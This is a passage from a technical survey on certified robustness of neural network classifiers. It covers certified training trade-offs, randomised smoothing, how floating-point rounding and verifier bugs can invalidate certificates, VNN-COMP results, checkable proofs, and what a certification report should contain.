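At the smaller perturbation sizes, the newer methods improve greatly on intervals alone in both columns. At 8/255, they raise accuracy on unaltered images, but certified accuracy for the ReLU networks has hardly changed. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* concludes that progress there has stalled. In its experiments, which gave every method the same tuning budget, plain interval training was still among the best choices at 8/255 for anyone who puts accuracy on unaltered images first.

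Small differences between methods may not be reliable, because researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images, which inflates the results. When *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* tuned on held-out training images instead, the trade-offs on CIFAR-10 were worse for every method. Results also depend on the choice of teacher and settings. In a controlled comparison at 2/255, the AD-CERT paper measured a certified accuracy of 59.80% for CC-Dist, compared with the 64.60% that De Palma obtained.

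The verifier's time limit can also lower certified accuracy. The VNN-COMP networks needed 60,000 checks, one for each test image and network, and α,β-CROWN reached its 1,000-second limit on 2,994 of them. The wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 accounts for 1,433 of these. Its certified accuracy is lower than the standard CNN-7's, but it would overtake the CNN-7, by 74.61% to 72.62%, if all the undecided images were robust.

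Ladner and colleagues call complete verification a major bottleneck for further progress, but shorter time limits seem to be enough for comparing training methods. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds and found the same best trade-offs. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the shorter limit reduced the total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208.

### What the lost accuracy pays for

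Some of the lost accuracy is due to robustness itself. If two images with different labels differ by less than 2ε in every pixel, their balls overlap, and no classifier can be both correct and robust on both. Even without overlap, a boundary that has to avoid every ball is harder to learn. The accuracy of De Palma's attack-trained networks, which have no bounds in their loss, fell from 88.23% to 78.16% on unaltered images when ε rose from 2/255 to 8/255.

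Making a network provable costs more on top of that. De Palma compared each attack-trained teacher with the certified network that learned from it:

| ε | Network | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Certified, first 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Attack-trained | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | Certified training | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Attack-trained | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
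| 8/255 | Certified training | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

At 8/255, training for provability lowered accuracy by 23 points on unaltered images but by only about five under attack. Most of the lost correct answers were therefore ones an attacker could have overturned anyway. A user who expects few attacks would still see nearly the full 23-point drop.

After certified training, tighter bounds at certification would raise certified accuracy very little at 8/255. AD-CERT's network there has a certified accuracy of 35.84% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 36.69%, so even a perfect verifier could certify less than one percentage point more.

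Loose bounds do more damage during training. Balauca and colleagues describe interval training as severe regularisation, which restricts the weights so much that the network loses capacity to fit the data. The AD-CERT paper's results on TinyImageNet support this. As α, the weight on the interval loss, fell from 0.05 to 0.0005, accuracy rose both on unaltered images and under attack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, and dropped sharply only when α became very small. If robustness itself caused all the lost accuracy, lowering α would not have improved all three measures at once.

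At 8/255, over-regularisation looks like a weaker explanation for the low certified accuracy, since putting less weight on intervals has barely raised it. Robustness itself does not impose the limit of about 36% either, since SortNet reaches 40.39% certified accuracy. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation at this perturbation size. If so, the difficulty may lie in finding a suitable network by training, and not simply in representing the right function. The clipping theorem of Mao and colleagues shows that any such function has a network that joint constraints bound exactly on a given input set.

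### Networks with a built-in certificate

SortNet is 1-Lipschitz, so changing every input by at most ε changes each output by at most ε. A margin is the difference between two logits, so it can fall by at most 2ε, and any margin above 2ε at the original input certifies robustness without a relaxation. The maximum of two inputs is also 1-Lipschitz. In the two-input network, z_A is constant and z_B can rise by at most ε, so a margin of 0.75 at the centre proves robustness for every ε below 0.75, which is the exact threshold that the triangle relaxation could not give.

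Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, instead use convexity for problems such as spam filtering, where an attacker wants spam to pass as ordinary mail but has no reason to do the opposite. Their network predicts "spam" when its score, a convex function of simple features of the input, is positive. A convex function never falls below its tangent plane, so the score cannot reach zero until the plane does. Dividing the score by the steepness of the plane and by a limit on how fast the features can change gives a certified radius directly. The method provides no certificate for ordinary mail.

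### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing places no demands on the network's design, because it only has to run the network f on noisy copies of the input. Its certificate belongs to the smoothed classifier g, not to f. If f returns one class with probability at least p under the Gaussian noise, and p is above one half, then g returns that class everywhere within a Euclidean distance of

σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

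where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

The program must estimate p by sampling, which typically takes thousands of noisy copies per input, according to Pfrommer and colleagues. The method also suits Euclidean balls better than the ℓ∞ balls used in most of this work. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.74. With σ = 0.5, certifying that distance requires a p of about 0.9997.

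In the two-input network, f and g can predict different classes at the same input. With T = 1.25 and the logit of B treated as exactly max(x₁, x₂), f predicts A at (1, 1), and the triangle relaxation certifies this for any ε below 0.125. Under noise with σ = 0.5, each input stays below 1.25 with probability 0.69, and f returns A only when both do, which has probability 0.48. The smoothed classifier g therefore predicts B at (1, 1), with a certified radius of about 0.03.

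## Checking that a certificate is valid for the deployed network

A certificate is a proof about an ideal network whose weights, activations and logits are real numbers. The deployed network approximates this ideal network, usually in 32-bit floating point (float32). Someone who receives a certificate has to check whether the proof holds despite rounding errors, whether the verifier's result is correct, and which inputs the proof covers.

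### Why rounding can break a proof

A float32 number has 24 significant binary digits, so rounding can change the result of nearly any addition or multiplication in a network by about 6 parts in 100 million. The order of additions also affects the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU may add the terms of a weighted sum in a different order from a CPU, so the same network file can produce slightly different logits on the two.

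These errors change the predicted class only where the margin is close to zero. Suppose the two-input network has T = 1.00000001. Its smallest margin over the square is 0.00000001, so the ideal network is robust. But float32 numbers just above 1 are about 0.00000012 apart, so the deployed program stores T as 1. At the input (1, 0.5), both logits are exactly 1, and a program that breaks ties in favour of B predicts B. With T = 1.25, the smallest margin is 0.25, which is far too large for rounding to change the prediction in a network this small.

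A loose enclosing set gives some accidental protection against rounding error, because the true margin is larger than the certified one. A complete verifier gives less, since it can certify inputs right up to the boundary. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) adjusted the brightness of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images until the complete verifier MIPVerify could only just prove robustness, then searched near the worst allowed input. They found images inside the ball that the deployed network misclassified, although MIPVerify had ruled them out. The five PyTorch convolution routines they tested had different rounding errors, so they searched for each routine's failures separately.

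### Theoretical and practical soundness

Many verifiers now account for rounding in their own calculations, but this does not make their certificates valid for the deployed program. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the ideal network's output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program can produce. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic achieves only theoretical soundness.

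Eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, DeepPoly and DeepZ, were tested on networks designed to behave differently in different computing environments. None was sound in practice. One network classified 98.11% of MNIST test images correctly at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another. Some of the others behaved differently when the hardware, software library or batch size changed.

Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a network, so this result matters most when certifying a network from an untrusted source. Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier, and they expect any such verifier to need strong assumptions about the deployment. If the deployed program always performs its operations in one known order, bounds computed in that order with the same precision and rounding rules are valid for it, but parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the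 next.

### How much rounding matters in ordinary networks

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for false certificates from a certifier that calculates in exact fractions. The certifier uses an upper limit on how fast each margin can change with Euclidean distance, so its bounds are looser than a complete verifier's. On three ordinarily deployed image classifiers in float32, the search found false certificates only for radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. In float16, the radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³.

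At the radii normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, the search found no false certificates for the test images. Murray also altered the weights to amplify rounding errors. The altered MNIST network still had 98.33% accuracy, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. On the altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 were false, or 7.9% of those issued. The certifier never checks how the program rounds, so it could not distinguish the altered networks from the originals.

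The remedy is to subtract a limit on the rounding error from the margin. Murray certifies an input x only if, for every rival class,

m̂(x) − Lε − E_x − E_ball > 0.

Here m̂(x) is the margin that the program computes at x, and L is the most that the exact margin can change per unit of distance. The exact margin at x is at most E_x below m̂(x). Moving within the ball can lower the exact margin by at most Lε, and the program's margin at the new input is at most E_ball below the exact margin there. The method also checks that no number in the calculation grows too large for the format.

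The same argument works for a convex outer bound, and it needs only one rounding term, E_ball, because the lower bound b_j already applies to the exact margin throughout the ball. The certificate holds for the program if b_j > E_ball and the certifier allowed for rounding when it computed b_j.

Murray measured how many certificates this stricter test loses in float32. The last column uses a 64-bit run of the same network to measure some of the rounding error instead of assuming the worst:

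| Data | Certified, ignoring rounding | Worst-case rounding limit | Limit with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

A network of the same design lost only 1.16 points on handwritten characters, so the network's size does not explain the large loss on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers, and the CIFAR-10 inputs are about 200 times as large as ε, compared with 35 times for the characters. The method certified nothing in float16, and nothing on the altered networks at the normal radii. It does not cover GPU routines that merge several operations into one.

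DeepPoly, which bounds each neuron with two lines, can lose far more certified accuracy when it accounts for float32 rounding. In Murray's tests on CIFAR-10, the share of images that it certified and the network classified correctly fell from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though the test left out some of the rounding. On MNIST, the share fell only from 97.09% to 96.73%. DeepPoly widens its bounds at every multiplication, and the extra width accumulates from layer to layer. Adding a single rounding term at the end may therefore be better for convex bounds in general.

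Most leading tools include no such term. Murray says that α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and NNV assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations. PyRAT's developers claimed floating-point soundness without qualification in the competition report by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 they limited the claim to CPUs, but entered the tool on a machine with a GPU. Murray describes PyRAT's method as a remedy for rounding in the certifier's own calculations, so even on a CPU it may not cover rounding in the deployed network.

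### Verifying the code itself

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network. Tools for checking ordinary C code already model floating-point arithmetic and can catch errors that a proof over real numbers misses. For example, the activation function x/(1 + |x|) never decreases in real arithmetic, but in float32 it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

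Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight such tools on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers. The examples ranged from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools answered 11% of the examples correctly and 3% incorrectly. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Giving the tools code for mathematical functions such as the hyperbolic tangent hardly helped.

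α,β-CROWN settled properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 800 times as many as the largest network here. Nobody can yet replace the real-number proof with a direct proof about the code for a network of that size.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

A bug can also make a verifier wrong about the ideal network. Developers can test for false proofs by planting counterexamples. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks, including PGD with 1,000 restarts, failed to find. A verifier's initial attack is therefore likely to fail, so the verifier has to attempt a proof, and any proof of robustness it reports is false.

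The benchmark exposed false proofs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. On one network with an average-pooling layer, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported proofs for all nine planted cases when they split on neurons. Both relied on the auto_LiRPA library, which wrongly treated the step between pooling windows as always equal to their width. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an external solver.

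SAT ReLU, another benchmark in VNN-COMP, tests for both kinds of wrong answer. It turns 100 logic puzzles, half of which have a solution, into networks, so the correct answer is always known.

A recipient can run a simpler check with the network alone. ACT, one of the 2026 entries, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results lie within the bounds it computed. If a tool claimed that z_B never exceeds 0.9 in the two-input network, running the network on the input (1, 0.5) would show that the claim is false. Passing this check does not prove the bounds correct, since the samples may miss the inputs that violate them.

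In the main part of VNN-COMP 2026, Ladner and colleagues counted 955 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, 1 for α,β-CROWN, and none for Vibecheck or PyRAT. These counts combine false proofs with claims of a violation that lacked a valid counterexample, so they don't measure how many certificates were false. Agate's developer reported a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid, which probably explains most of the 955. The organisers accepted 254 of Agate's proofs and none of its counterexamples.

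A low count of incorrect or missing results does not show that a tool's proofs are sound either. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that this is unsound. Yet the organisers credited it with 204 proofs and recorded only two incorrect or missing results. Comparing tools exposes a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using known answers as ground truth for benchmarks that have them.

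Because the competition allows a tolerance of 0.0001, two opposite answers can both earn full points close to the boundary. For example, with T = 1.00005, one tool can correctly prove robustness while another submits (1, 0.5), where the margin is 0.00005, as a counterexample. The organisers calculate the outputs with one fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software on a CPU, so the decision is repeatable. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that another program could still classify a borderline input differently.

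### Proofs that a small program can check

Recipients would not have to rely on the verifier if it supplied a proof they could check themselves. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), proving a mature verifier correct would be close to infeasible because it is so large and complicated. A proof checker can be much smaller.

The dual multipliers from the linear program can serve as such a proof. For the two-input network with T = 1.75, the verifier supplies the three multipliers (1, ½ and ½) that limit z_B to 1.5, and the checker only has to add up the weighted constraints. The Farkas lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a system of linear constraints has no solution.

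If the verifier splits the problem, the proof becomes a tree with a set of multipliers for each final case. With T = 1.25, the tree has two cases, one for each state of the unstable ReLU. The checker confirms that neither case allows a counterexample and that the two together cover the whole square.

Marabou can produce proofs of this kind for several piecewise-linear activation functions. Its first checker was part of Marabou itself, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains. Researchers later built a separate checker and proved it correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes it as the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

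Proofs can be long because the verifier records many intermediate results that the final argument does not need. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes these unneeded results, and its best algorithm reduced the average proof size by 37% to 82% and the average checking time by 30% to 88%. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) first replaces the network with a simpler one whose possible outputs include all those of the original. Any verifier can search for a simplified network that satisfies the property. A proof-producing verifier then has to prove the property only for that network, and a second proof shows that the simplification was valid.

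VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs, although Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a long-term goal. A checked proof covers only the constraints given to the checker. If those constraints describe the ideal network, as Marabou's do, the proof does not account for rounding in the deployed program.

### What a valid certificate leaves open

A certificate can be valid even when the predicted label is wrong. On the HIGGS data, Murray's comparison that ignored rounding certified 82.88% of the test points, but only 62.69% were both certified and correctly classified. About a fifth of all test points were therefore certified to keep a wrong label throughout the ball.

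The certificate also applies only to the stated perturbations, measured at the verified network's input. Suppose the system divides pixel values by 0.25 before they reach the network. If ε = 8/255 refers to the original pixels, the network's inputs can change by about 0.125. If it refers to the divided values, the original pixels can change by only 2/255. The proof also does not cover cropping or resizing done before this point.

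Verifiers can handle some other kinds of change if someone can describe them as an input set. One VNN-COMP benchmark puts a second network in front of a digit classifier to produce sheared versions of an image. The verifier then checks a range of inputs to the combined network. The guarantee covers only the distortions the second network can generate. Another benchmark covers camera movements, but Ladner and colleagues' examples are movements of only 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees.

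Text raises a similar problem. A VNN-COMP benchmark for sentence classifiers converts rewordings of a sentence into lists of 30 numbers and verifies the classifier over the smallest box that contains them all. A rewording not in that set may fall outside the box, even if it means the same thing.

A certificate covers only the balls that the verifier checked. A certified accuracy of 60% on 100 randomly chosen images has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, compared with about one point on 10,000 images. Neither result guarantees that the network is robust on a particular new image, or that the accuracy will be the same on images from a different source. A fast certifier can check each new input as it arrives. Murray's certifier takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-off calculation for each network.

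### What a certification report should state

A recipient needs the following details to judge a certificate or repeat the check. The invented example in the last column gives a certified accuracy of 61.2%. Because 87 images are undecided, the share that is both correct and robust in real arithmetic lies between 61.2% and 69.9%.

| Item | What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Network file | Exact file and a checksum to identify it | `signs-v4.onnx`, SHA-256 checksum attached |
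| Preprocessing | Every step before the verified network | Resize to 48 × 48, then divide pixels by 255 |
| Norm and ε | Shape, size and units of the allowed change | ℓ∞, ε = 2/255 on the 0-to-1 scale, after resizing |
| Arithmetic | What the proof assumes and how the deployed network runs | Proof assumes real arithmetic, with no rounding limit; network runs in float32 on a CPU with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 |
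| Tool version | Version, settings and any checkable proof | Verifier Q 2.3, settings attached, no proof files |
| Timeouts | Time limit and how many inputs reached it | 300 seconds per image; 80 images reached the limit |
| Inputs tested | How many, how chosen, and how many correctly classified | 1,000 random test images, 870 correctly classified |
| Certified | Correctly classified inputs with a proof | 612 |
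| Refuted | Correctly classified inputs with a counterexample confirmed by running the network | 171 |
| Undecided | Correctly classified inputs with neither | 87 |
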